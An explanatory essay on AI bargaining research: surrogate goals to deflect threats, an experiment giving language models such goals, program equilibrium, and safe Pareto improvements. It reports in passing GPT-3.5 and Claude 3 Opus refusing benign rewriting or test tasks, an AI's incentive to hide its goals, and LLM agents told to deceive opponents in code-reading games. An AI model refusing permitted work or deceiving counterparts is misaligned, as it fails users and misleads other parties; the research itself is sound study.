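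DiGiovanni's exception has a weakness, because the AI would have to decide for itself whether humans were out of reach and whether its new goal was harmless. Developers could avoid this by deciding in advance which surrogate goals, if any, the AI may adopt. They might have to decide early anyway, since DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

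## Can a substitute goal draw threats away from what matters?

A desire for revenge can prevent attacks. A *surrogate goal* has the more modest purpose of reducing the harm done when someone carries out a threat, and it leaves the agent as open to threats as before.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), which introduced the term, gives the example of Alice, who fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her goals so that she also dreads the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. If she dreads it enough, an extortionist can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

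Baumann thought the idea was more realistic for advanced AI than for people. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

### A threat to burn $100

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. A business owner lets an AI make some decisions, and a rival threatens to spend $100 on negative ads unless the AI withdraws from the local market. The owner could tell the AI to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on the ads.

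Suppose withdrawing would cost the owner $300 and bring the rival $200, and the advertising would do $1,000 of damage. The AI can't be sure the rival is serious, so it refuses 20 percent of the time. In fact, the rival always follows through. The table lists the owner's result first.

| | Rival threatens advertising | Rival threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| **AI gives in (80%)** | −$300, $200 | −$300, $200 |
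| **AI refuses (20%)** | −$1,000, −$100 | $0, −$100 |
| **Average** | −$440, $140 | −$240, $140 |

The rival averages $140 either way, so it has no reason to object to the change. The owner's average loss falls by $200, entirely because of the cases in which the AI refuses. The owner still loses an average of $240 from giving in, which the surrogate goal doesn't change. The surrogate goal saves the owner more when bargaining fails more often. If the AI refused half the time, the owner's average loss would fall from $650 to $150.

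Under the AI's effective objective, the burned money is a $1,000 loss, so the second column is no better than the first. The owner's underlying values have not changed, and under them the burned money is not a loss. A locked steering wheel helps player 1 when player 2 gives way and hurts it when player 2 doesn't, whereas a surrogate goal benefits the owner only when nobody gives way.

Baumann also suggests choosing a surrogate goal whose violation the AI's owner would welcome. The AI might be made averse to the rival giving $100 to the owner's favourite charity, so that a threat would do some good if carried out. Baumann considers this version especially brittle, partly because the AI must not start discouraging such donations when nobody is making threats.

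### When would the rival switch?

If the AI fears both threats equally, the rival will make whichever is cheaper to carry out. Suppose the advertising would also win the rival $40 worth of customers, so that its net cost is $60. The rival then averages $148 by threatening to advertise and $140 by threatening to burn $100, so it keeps threatening to advertise.

A surrogate threat can also be so cheap to carry out that it attracts threats nobody would otherwise have made. If the AI refused 70 percent of the time, the rival would lose $10 on average by threatening to spend $100 on advertising, so it would leave the owner alone. But if the AI were just as afraid of something that cost the rival only $20, threatening that instead would earn the rival $46 on average.

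Baumann calls a goal *threatener-neutral* if it makes threats neither more nor less attractive. This is hard to arrange because the difficulty of carrying out a threat varies over time and between threateners. Advances in mining, for example, could make platinum spheres easy to produce. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten when the original goal does. The surrogate should also allow for threats of any size. If Alice dreads only one particular sphere, an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes may add a death threat. If she dreads larger spheres more, he can threaten a larger one instead.

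The AI also has to be equally ready to concede to either threat. If it gave in to threats of burning money only 75 percent of the time, the rival would average $125 from them and go back to advertising. Even when cost and readiness match, the rival is indifferent between the two threats, so it needs a small incentive to choose the harmless one.

DiGiovanni calls a policy *α-concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a harmless threat as to an equally credible real threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. When α is very slightly above 1, the policy is simply *concession-equivalent*. If α is 1.05, the AI is as likely to give in to a threat to burn about $95 as to an equally credible threat of $100 of advertising. The rival then averages $141 from the harmless threat and $140 from the real one.

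A larger α can make up for a rival's doubt that the goal is real. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the AI doesn't care about burned money and will always refuse. It then expects the AI to give in 76 percent of the time, and will prefer the harmless threat only if carrying it out costs less than $50, which requires an α above 2. If the rival's doubt exceeds 12.5 percent, no α is large enough, because the rival would choose advertising even if the harmless threat cost nothing to carry out.

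Such doubts may be hard to remove. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018) that people learn what an agent cares about mainly by watching what it does. A rival that sees the AI answering bad reviews every day can tell that it cares about the owner's reputation. An AI that shows no concern about burning money until someone threatens to burn some provides no such evidence. It could show its concern by campaigning against burning banknotes, but that would waste the owner's resources.

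An AI that has adopted a surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, since nobody will threaten a goal they don't know about. Baumann suggests announcing the change beforehand, or building AIs with surrogate goals from the start and making those goals visible to everyone. A rival that still doubts the AI has a surrogate goal will threaten to advertise, and the AI will respond as it always did, so the owner is no worse off than without the surrogate goal.

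Even a fully visible goal can fail if the rival knows something that the AI doesn't. The advertising might cost the rival anything from $60 to $140, depending on how customers would react, and perhaps only the rival knows the figure. If the AI treats the rival burning $100 as equivalent to the advertising, the rival will still threaten to advertise whenever the true cost is below $100. To deflect every such threat, the AI would have to fear the rival burning slightly less than $60 as much as it fears the advertising. That would make threats more profitable for a rival whose advertising costs $140, raising its average gain from $132 to about $148. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models how such private information affects surrogate goals. Without private information, an arbitrarily small inducement would be enough to deflect the threat.

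The choice of goal becomes harder when several people care about the same thing. Alice's relatives don't want her to die either. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat involving Alice's sphere frightens only Alice, while a death threat still frightens the whole family, so an extortionist may prefer the death threat. If they all adopt the same goal, some may have to respond to threats that would previously have concerned only the others. Baumann proposes that everyone choose surrogate goals that are as similar or different as their original goals, but it isn't clear how they would coordinate.

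Yudkowsky also objected that the new goals may not last. Once Alice really dreads the sphere, she has the same reason as before to adopt a harmless substitute for it, or to stop caring about it. Baumann replies that she could also come to care about keeping her new goals. An updateless agent could avoid the problem by keeping its original goals and treating a threat to make a sphere as it would a death threat.

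### Why not refuse every threat?

If the rival knows that the AI never gives in, the rival can only lose by making a threat, so the owner loses nothing, compared with an average loss of $240 with the surrogate goal. But if the rival doesn't believe this, or has already bound itself to carry out its threat, the owner suffers the full $1,000 of damage. With these numbers, never conceding is worse than the surrogate goal if there is more than a 24 percent chance that the rival will threaten the advertising and carry it out anyway.

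Refusing every threat also deprives the rival of the $140 it could otherwise expect. Baumann warns that threateners may punish an agent for adopting such a policy, to discourage others from doing the same, and that they would target something the agent really cares about. A surrogate goal gives them no such reason to punish the agent. Baumann doesn't consider this argument decisive, and thinks a commitment never to concede might still prove valuable. An agent could adopt a surrogate goal first and consider a tougher policy afterwards, so that any punishment would fall on the surrogate goal.

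The owner could instead pay the rival to go away. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that the right payment depends on how much the rival would gain by making threats. That gain is $140 here, but the owner may not know it. A surrogate goal works without an estimate of the rival's gain.

Another option is to make the AI slightly less willing to give in to real threats. If it gave in to the advertising threat 70 percent of the time instead of 80, the rival would average only $110 from that threat and would clearly prefer to threaten to burn money. But a rival who has never heard of surrogate goals might still threaten to advertise, and the owner's average loss would then be $510 instead of $440.

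### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. They used models from the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, released in 2023 and 2024. Newer models are far more capable.

GPT-4 drafted 101 threat scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. If he doesn't, it will spend some of its own money spreading damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, it will burn the same amount of money instead. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which the threatener would spend the money on something like baking pineapple pizzas.

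The models needed careful instructions for the test to work. In early trials, some never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial because they already treated real and surrogate threats alike. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers suspect this is because people in the models' training text seldom make threats without some reason to think they will work. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore ineffective ones, and included examples of both.

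They then compared three main methods:

- *Prompting.* The instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user.
- *Fine-tuning.* The researchers gave GPT-3.5 further training on example responses. In the simplest version, it learned to answer each threat to burn money as it had answered the matching ordinary threat. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
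- *Three steps.* One request asked the model whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second asked the model to rewrite this as an ordinary threat. A third, in a fresh conversation, asked for a response to the rewritten scenario.

Because the model answers the threat in a fresh conversation, it doesn't know that the threat is harmless. Knowing this might make it less willing to concede. The fresh conversation also means that the model answering the threat never has a surrogate goal. Only the whole system behaves as if it had one, so a rival would have to check both the model and the program that connects the three steps.

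For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change. With only 20 samples, the two estimates would typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance, even if the model gave in to both threats half the time. The researchers corrected for this when they averaged the squared differences across scenarios.

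They also checked whether the models' behaviour had changed where it shouldn't have. They used the ordinary and pointless threats, along with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The burning would be accidental in 950 of these and intentional in 266, often as performance art.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Response to ordinary threats | Response to pointless threats | Change when nobody makes a threat |
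|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | Poor | Changed | Varied between models | Just over 5%, or over 10% without written reasoning |
| **Fine-tuning** | Best | Little or no change | Generally good | About 9% |
| **Three steps** | Close second | Little or no change | Good | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects. When the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original text and responds as usual. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, which left usable responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

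Refusals also account for some of the damage from prompting. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on standard tests of ability when given the surrogate-goal instructions, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements about goals and personality. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on ability.

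The fine-tuned model did better when it learned from its own earlier responses than when it learned from GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was more capable. This may be because the aim was to preserve how the model already responded to threats.

The experiment shows that a program can treat two kinds of threat alike, but it doesn't test whether a rival would switch to the harmless one. The threats were fixed texts, so no threatener had to decide whether the surrogate goal was genuine. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that later studies could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat. Newer models might follow the simple instructions better than the ones tested.

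### Does safety make the owner bolder?

Once the rival has switched to burning money, the owner loses nothing if the AI refuses, so the owner would like it to refuse every time. A rival that foresees this may keep threatening to advertise. DiGiovanni points to Kovarik's formal version of this objection, which uses a game between a merchant and some bandits.

The bandits ambush the merchant's caravan, which can give in or resist. The merchant promises that the caravan will respond to unarmed bandits just as it would to armed ones. The merchant's payoff comes first.

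| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

If the caravan would have given in to armed bandits and the merchant keeps the promise, both sides gain when the bandits leave their weapons at home. But coming unarmed is better for the bandits whatever the caravan does, and once they are unarmed, the merchant gets 9 instead of 4 by telling the caravan to resist. In the only equilibrium, the bandits come unarmed and get −1, which is less than the 3 they used to get and the 1 they would get by giving up robbery and farming.

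The same reasoning leads to a bad result if the bandits are instead rangers who keep the forest safe in return for a share of the goods. If the rangers leave, the merchant loses 1 by using the road and gets 0 by staying at home, so both sides end up worse off than when each got 3. And if the bandits can commit before the merchant does, they will come armed and force the caravan to give in, as before.

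This can happen without anyone planning it. If most threats are harmless, owners whose AIs happen to refuse more often will earn more, and other owners may copy them or go out of business. Kovarik thinks surrogate goals will help in some settings but doubts they could prevent most threats from being carried out.

One reply is that the merchant should make a stronger promise, which is that the caravan will treat unarmed bandits as it would have treated armed ones if unarmed robbery had never been an option. On this view, bandits should disarm only in return for such a promise. Kovarik accepted the distinction but didn't see how anyone could make this commitment, because a world without surrogate goals might be so different that nobody could say how the caravan would have behaved there.

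The promise is easier to keep if the owner lets someone else make every later decision. For example, two companies could pay their lawyers as if burned money were a real loss. A lawyer on these terms would ignore a client who asked them never to give in, though the client could still have chosen an unusually stubborn lawyer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists a similar arrangement, in which an AI leaves its future bargaining decisions to a successor with a surrogate goal.

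### Goals before demands

The same problem arises when the owner makes the demands. Suppose the owner and the rival share a market worth $3,000, and the owner could ask for 60 percent of it instead of 50. The rival will agree with 75 percent probability, which would bring the owner an extra $300. Otherwise the owner keeps 50 percent and the rival retaliates, either with advertising that does $1,000 of damage or by burning money.

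An AI with a surrogate goal counts either kind of retaliation as a $1,000 loss. Asking for 60 percent would lose it $25 on average, so it asks for 50 percent. An owner who knows the rival will only burn money expects to gain $225 by asking for 60 percent, and therefore does so. If the owner sets the demand before giving the AI its surrogate goal, the AI is left with a demand it would not have chosen. This is why DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may have to come first.

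DiGiovanni describes two standards for deciding whether an agent's demands are too high. *Participation independence* requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the arrangement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

An AI might demand 60 percent from everyone because it expects most of them to make only harmless threats. This meets the first standard, since the AI treats everyone alike, but it fails the second if the AI would have demanded only 50 percent from someone it knew would make real threats. Such an opponent now faces a higher demand than before and may respond with a real attack. It is unclear which standard others would insist on, and the second is probably harder to meet. Oesterheld worries that someone who expects to use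 surrogate goals in 20 years could make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train the AI.

These problems are about keeping behaviour the same after adopting a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, and the general theory of these improvements also has a gap, because an agent might prefer some third option to both its old strategy and the improved one.

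If surrogate goals work, one might expect people to use them already. Baumann suggests that strong reactions to flag burning could be seen as a surrogate goal for a country's success, though probably not a deliberate one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat in place of battle, and "counting coup", in which warriors on the American Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. People may have less use for surrogate goals than AIs would, because they find it harder to prove what they care about or to act consistently on an adopted goal.

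### Threats with no harmless counterpart

A surrogate goal can replace only actions that someone takes because the target dislikes them. Bandits can threaten a caravan with toy guns instead of real ones, but imaginary goods would be no use to them. Similarly, if the rival's advertising won enough customers to pay for itself, the rival would run it whether or not the AI gave in.

Real threats also allow responses other than giving in or refusing, the only two choices in the experiment. The owner might answer negative advertising with a positive campaign. Suppose the campaign costs $200 and prevents $700 of the $1,000 in damage, reducing the total loss to $500. Burned money does no damage that a campaign could repair, but an AI that still treats burning it as a $1,000 loss will give in too easily. The AI therefore has to estimate how well a campaign would have worked against advertising that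 the rival never planned in detail.

Third parties can also complicate the comparison. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a threat against one party may draw in a third party whom the harmless substitute would not affect. If the advertising would also hurt the owner's suppliers, they might offer to help pay for a response, but they have no reason to care if the rival burns its own money. The AI would then have to respond to the substitute as if the suppliers were offering help, and it is no longer clear what treating the two threats alike would mean.

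## What can agents agree on when they can read each other's instructions?

An agent can adopt a surrogate goal without the other side's cooperation. Agents that can read each other's instructions can also make *conditional commitments*, which depend on what the other side has committed to. For example, a state might commit to keeping a truce only with an opponent that has made the same commitment.

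Researchers study such commitments with *program games*, in which each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's source code as input and chooses an action for its player. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs where no player could gain by submitting a different one.

### Cooperating with a copy

Suppose two players meet only once, in this prisoner's dilemma:

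| | Player 2 Cooperates | Player 2 Defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 Defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Player 1 can't improve on this by binding itself to cooperate, since player 2 would defect and get 5. But suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each player then gets 3. A player who submitted a different program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither can get 5, though both still prefer it to 3.

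This equilibrium is fragile because the programs compare text. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, the programs no longer match and both defect. The players must therefore agree in advance on the programming language and the exact wording of the program.

*Robust Program Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) proposes a program that responds to what the other program does instead of how it is written. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its response. If it always simulated, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With the 5 percent chance of cooperating immediately, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players cooperate.

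A program that always defects would get 5 against Oesterheld's program 5 percent of the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. In this game, no program averages more than 3 against Oesterheld's, as long as its chance of cooperating immediately is at most one third. The two programs don't need to share any text, but each must be able to run the other, and the other must behave in the simulation as it would in the real game. Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed a program that instead cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it.

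### Too many possible deals

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows that players who can make conditional commitments can reach almost any combination of payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone.

In Chicken, a player can guarantee itself 1 by Swerving. The payoffs in each of the three outcomes without a collision add up to 6, so the players can divide 6 in any way that gives each at least 1. Suppose player 1 wants 4. It can submit a program that checks whether player 2's program is an exact copy of itself. If it is, a shared random draw has player 1 Dare alone three times in four and player 2 Dare alone otherwise, which gives them 4 and 2 on average. If it isn't, player 1's program Dares. Player 2 gets 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

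But player 2 could write a program of the same kind that gives player 2 the payoff of 4. If each player submits its own version, the programs don't match, so both Dare and each player gets −9. The theorem shows which deals the players could sustain, but not which one they will choose. Schelling's house buyer and seller had the same problem with the price, and conditional commitments haven't solved it.

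Signing a joint agreement before the game might not solve the problem either. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers an agreement to toss a fair coin for who gets to Dare. If each driver expects to Dare while the other Swerves, neither sees the coin toss as an improvement. Even a driver who doesn't expect this has a reason to claim that they do.

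### Programs written by language models

Researchers used to study these games mainly through theory and hand-written programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs.

The researchers first tested whether 12 models could understand this kind of code. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. These models are now well behind the best available.

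Another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs that played against each other in two games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the other, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. A player gained one point for taking a coin of its own colour and lost two when the other player took a coin of that colour. Each series had ten matches, and after each match the model saw the opponent's latest program and could rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where this would help.

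The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't score much better than them. The cooperative agents lost a little to the other two types. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen in a large population if the more successful types became more common. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

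This is weak evidence about program equilibrium. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model moved towards simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even when players can't read each other's code. Its training text may also have included such rules. The population calculation compared only three types of agent, whereas a program equilibrium has to withstand any program a player could submit.

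### Improving a game without predicting it

Players who can't agree on a deal may still be able to agree on a change that helps them all. A *Pareto improvement* makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021, expanded for a journal in 2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to a game a *safe Pareto improvement* if every player is certain to do at least as well as it would have done in the original game. The players don't need to know, or agree on, how the original game would have gone.

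In one example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Each commission will raise an army, because an unarmed country risks invasion. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war with a payoff of −5 for each.

The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army, to send the country's leader to make any demand, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

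| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions count it | Without armies, true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −5. Otherwise nothing changes. The commissions' effective objective includes an aversion to diplomatic clashes that neither country shares, much as if both countries had adopted a surrogate goal.

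One of the two assumptions the argument needs is that removing a dominated action doesn't change how a game is played. In the original game, an unarmed country always does worse than one that raises an army and leaves the desert alone, so the commissions would never have considered going unarmed.

The other assumption is that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the actions and in the zero and unit of each player's utility. The zero and unit are arbitrary, so changing every payoff from *v* to 2*v* + 4, for example, leaves each player's preferences between gambles the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, explain why such assumptions are useful. Suppose someone has to decide whether two friends should play Chicken or receive $5 each. The answer depends on how the friends would play Chicken, and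 game theory has no accepted way to predict that. It is easier to believe that they would play two versions of Chicken the same way. If they would, and one version pays both friends more for every outcome, that version is the better choice.

This second assumption can fail, because people often coordinate by custom or by what an action is called, and both could change with the game. A commission might also make bolder demands once it knows that only pride is at stake, whatever its instructions tell it to feel.

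Each parliament must also make its instructions conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed regardless, Bobbesia would do better to raise an army. Aliceland's instructions could be to play the game without armies if Bobbesia has given matching instructions, and otherwise to demand the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such instructions form a program equilibrium, provided the original game would have given each side at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

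### Chicken with a way to concede

Aliceland has to trust that Bobbesia's commission really dreads a clash between leaders. A *token game* avoids this problem because the players take part themselves and keep their own goals. They agree in advance what they will do for each combination of arbitrary labels. Each player then writes down a label, and they reveal their labels at the same time.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also Concede:

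| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 would never choose to Concede, because Swerving always gives it more. But when player 2 Concedes, the payoffs add up to 8, and no other outcome totals more than 6. If the players can pay each other, they can share the extra 2.

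The players agree that each will write "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper. Unless both write "Dare", player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays it. The payment is 3 if only player 1 writes "Dare", 4 if both write "Swerve", and 5 if only player 2 writes "Dare". A payment of 3 leaves player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "Dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that they collide and a 7 in 12 chance that both Swerve, which gives each an average payoff of −2.

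| | Player 2 writes "Dare" | Player 2 writes "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 writes "Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Player 1 writes "Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* from ordinary Chicken has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. By the two assumptions, the players should therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game. No outcome leaves either player worse off, and both gain unless one would have Dared successfully, in which case that player gets 5 either way and only the other gains. If they would have played the mixed equilibrium, each player's average rises from 2.67 to 3.83, and real collisions fall from about one in 36 games to about one in 86.

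The token game has to keep enough risk of a collision to leave the contest between the players as it was in the original game. If they agreed that each would safely get 4 when both wrote "Dare", both would write it, and a player who expected to get 5 in the original game would refuse to take part.

Ordinary Chicken, without the option to Concede, has no extra payoff to share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can still gain by involving an outsider. The players agree to always Swerve, whatever moves they write down, and then to make payments that leave each with the payoff the written moves would have earned in Chicken. If both write "Dare", each has to give up 12, so they pay a total of 24 to the holder of a security they sold before the game. A buyer who expects this to happen once in 36 games would pay up to 2/3 for the security. If it sells at that price, splitting the proceeds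 raises each player's average from 2.67 to 3.

This works like insurance in reverse, since the players receive a fixed sum first and pay out if things go badly. The buyer must not be able to influence what the players write. The players also shouldn't learn the price until afterwards, because one of them might infer from it what others expect the opponent to do.

### How often do such improvements exist?

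Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine actions per player and checked which methods could produce a safe Pareto improvement.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Games in which both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing on a single outcome** | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| **The same, with payments** | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| **Giving delegates different goals** | 6.4% | 6.4% |
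| **The same, with payments** | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| **Token game** | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| **Token game, with players able to destroy some of their own payoff** | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| **Token game, with payments** | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments produce an improvement far more often than the other methods. In most of these games, though, only one player can gain, so the other has no particular reason to agree. If both have to gain, the advantage over delegates with different goals and payments is small. The experiment also uses random payoffs, which real conflicts don't have, so it is better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often any of them would help.

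### Promises that others can check afterwards

A delegate's goals are hard to verify, especially if the delegate is a person or a committee. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. A court or a concern for reputation can enforce such promises without anyone reading the players' minds or code.

Token games can work this way. In one example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries, and each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If both send their navies, they fight a war and get −10 each. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each.

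A country could also claim the whole seaway, including the part that belongs to the other. Neither would normally do this, because it would provoke damaging international outrage. But if both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, a total of 7 instead of 5. The countries can use this in a token game by drawing lots whenever one would have won 5 and the other 0. The winner of the token game then has a two-thirds chance of 8 and a one-third chance of −1. On average, the winner still gets 5 and the other now gets 2. Similar lotteries turn every other payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, without any payments. If the draw is public, observers can see whether each country did what the draw required.

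The players could also promise not to take certain actions, as in a disarmament treaty. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that finding a set of banned actions that is safe for everyone can be computationally very hard. However, there is an efficient method for finding token games that use lotteries.

A third possibility is for the players to reveal what they would have done and then follow the rule they have agreed on for that case. Two countries that would have gone to war could agree to replace war with a better outcome and leave every other outcome unchanged. If both players can prove what they would have done, they can improve any game in which they risk a wasteful outcome. A program with readable code may be able to prove this, but it is hard to see how a government could.

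Players may break a promise even if it can be checked afterwards. The country that loses the draw for the seaway would rather ignore the result, and there may be no court strong enough to stop it.

### Renegotiating after a clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proposed programs that keep the original demands but try to limit the damage when those demands clash. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary program as its default, which it follows against any opponent that doesn't renegotiate. Against one that does, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful, it proposes an outcome that is better for both sides, and carries it out if the other program proposes the same one.

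DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. The first demands that half of the successor's values be its own. The second demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. These demands are incompatible, so the device goes off. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same incompatible demands, but each then proposes that they both try to seize control without using a doomsday device. Since the proposals match, they do that instead.

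This is still a conflict, but a less destructive one. For a dispute over territory, DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning it would have in a war. In both cases, neither side has to lower its demand, so neither gives up bargaining power by agreeing.

But the AIs could also disagree about what to do instead of setting off the device, and then it would go off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program name a set of outcomes it would accept after a clash. If the two sets overlap, a rule known to both programs picks an outcome from the overlap that they can't both improve on.

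In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, the second is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0. If each player expects the other to give way to a firm demand, both insist on the slot they prefer, and they don't meet.

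An outcome is *efficient* if neither player could do better without making the other worse off. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a player loses nothing by also accepting outcomes that give the other player no more than the other player's own worst efficient outcome. If both do this, each is sure to get at least as much as in its own worst efficient outcome. Here that minimum is 1, so the players do at least as well as they would by meeting in the third slot. If player 1 accepted outcomes even better for player 2, player 2 could respond by rejecting everything else.

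In Chicken, the guarantee is also 1, which is what a player gets by Swerving when the other Dares, so it rules out the collision. In the house sale, the guarantee is worth nothing. The buyer's worst efficient outcome is to pay the full $20,000, which leaves him no better off than with no sale. The result therefore protects players from outcomes worse than giving in completely, but not from failing to make a profitable deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that no higher guarantee is possible under their assumptions.

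### What the players have to believe

This result holds even if the players' beliefs about each other are wrong, as long as each submits the program that is best by its own beliefs. But each also has to be certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this assumption plausible because a player who is willing to renegotiate accepts a few more outcomes, and none of them is better for its opponent than the opponent's worst efficient outcome, so the opponent has no reason to become less generous.

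DiGiovanni has since acknowledged two objections. An opponent may treat every program that is willing to renegotiate as an easy target, without studying the terms. The researcher Lukas Finnveden also pointed out that the published program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same general method, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The program could instead make its offer only to opponents that don't bargain harder. In April 2026, DiGiovanni thought this would probably work but had not confirmed it.

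The programs also have to read each other perfectly, so that each can tell what the other would have done against a different opponent.

### Would each side agree to take part?

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone at least as well off if everyone uses it, but a player may still have reasons to refuse. One is that the other side may insist on a different improvement. In Chicken with the option to Concede, another safe Pareto improvement would add 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leave player 2's unchanged. A player 1 that expects to Dare successfully would get 7 from it, compared with 5 from the token game above. Player 2 could propose the reverse. If neither accepts the other's proposal, they play the original game and may collide.

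A player might also worry that the arrangement will encourage the other side to demand more. Under *participation independence*, one of DiGiovanni's two standards for judging demands, a player may not raise its demand in response to the other side's agreement to take part. Renegotiation programs meet this standard if the players submit them at the same time. Each program's default demand is the same whether or not the opponent renegotiates, and no player can change it after seeing the opponent's choice.

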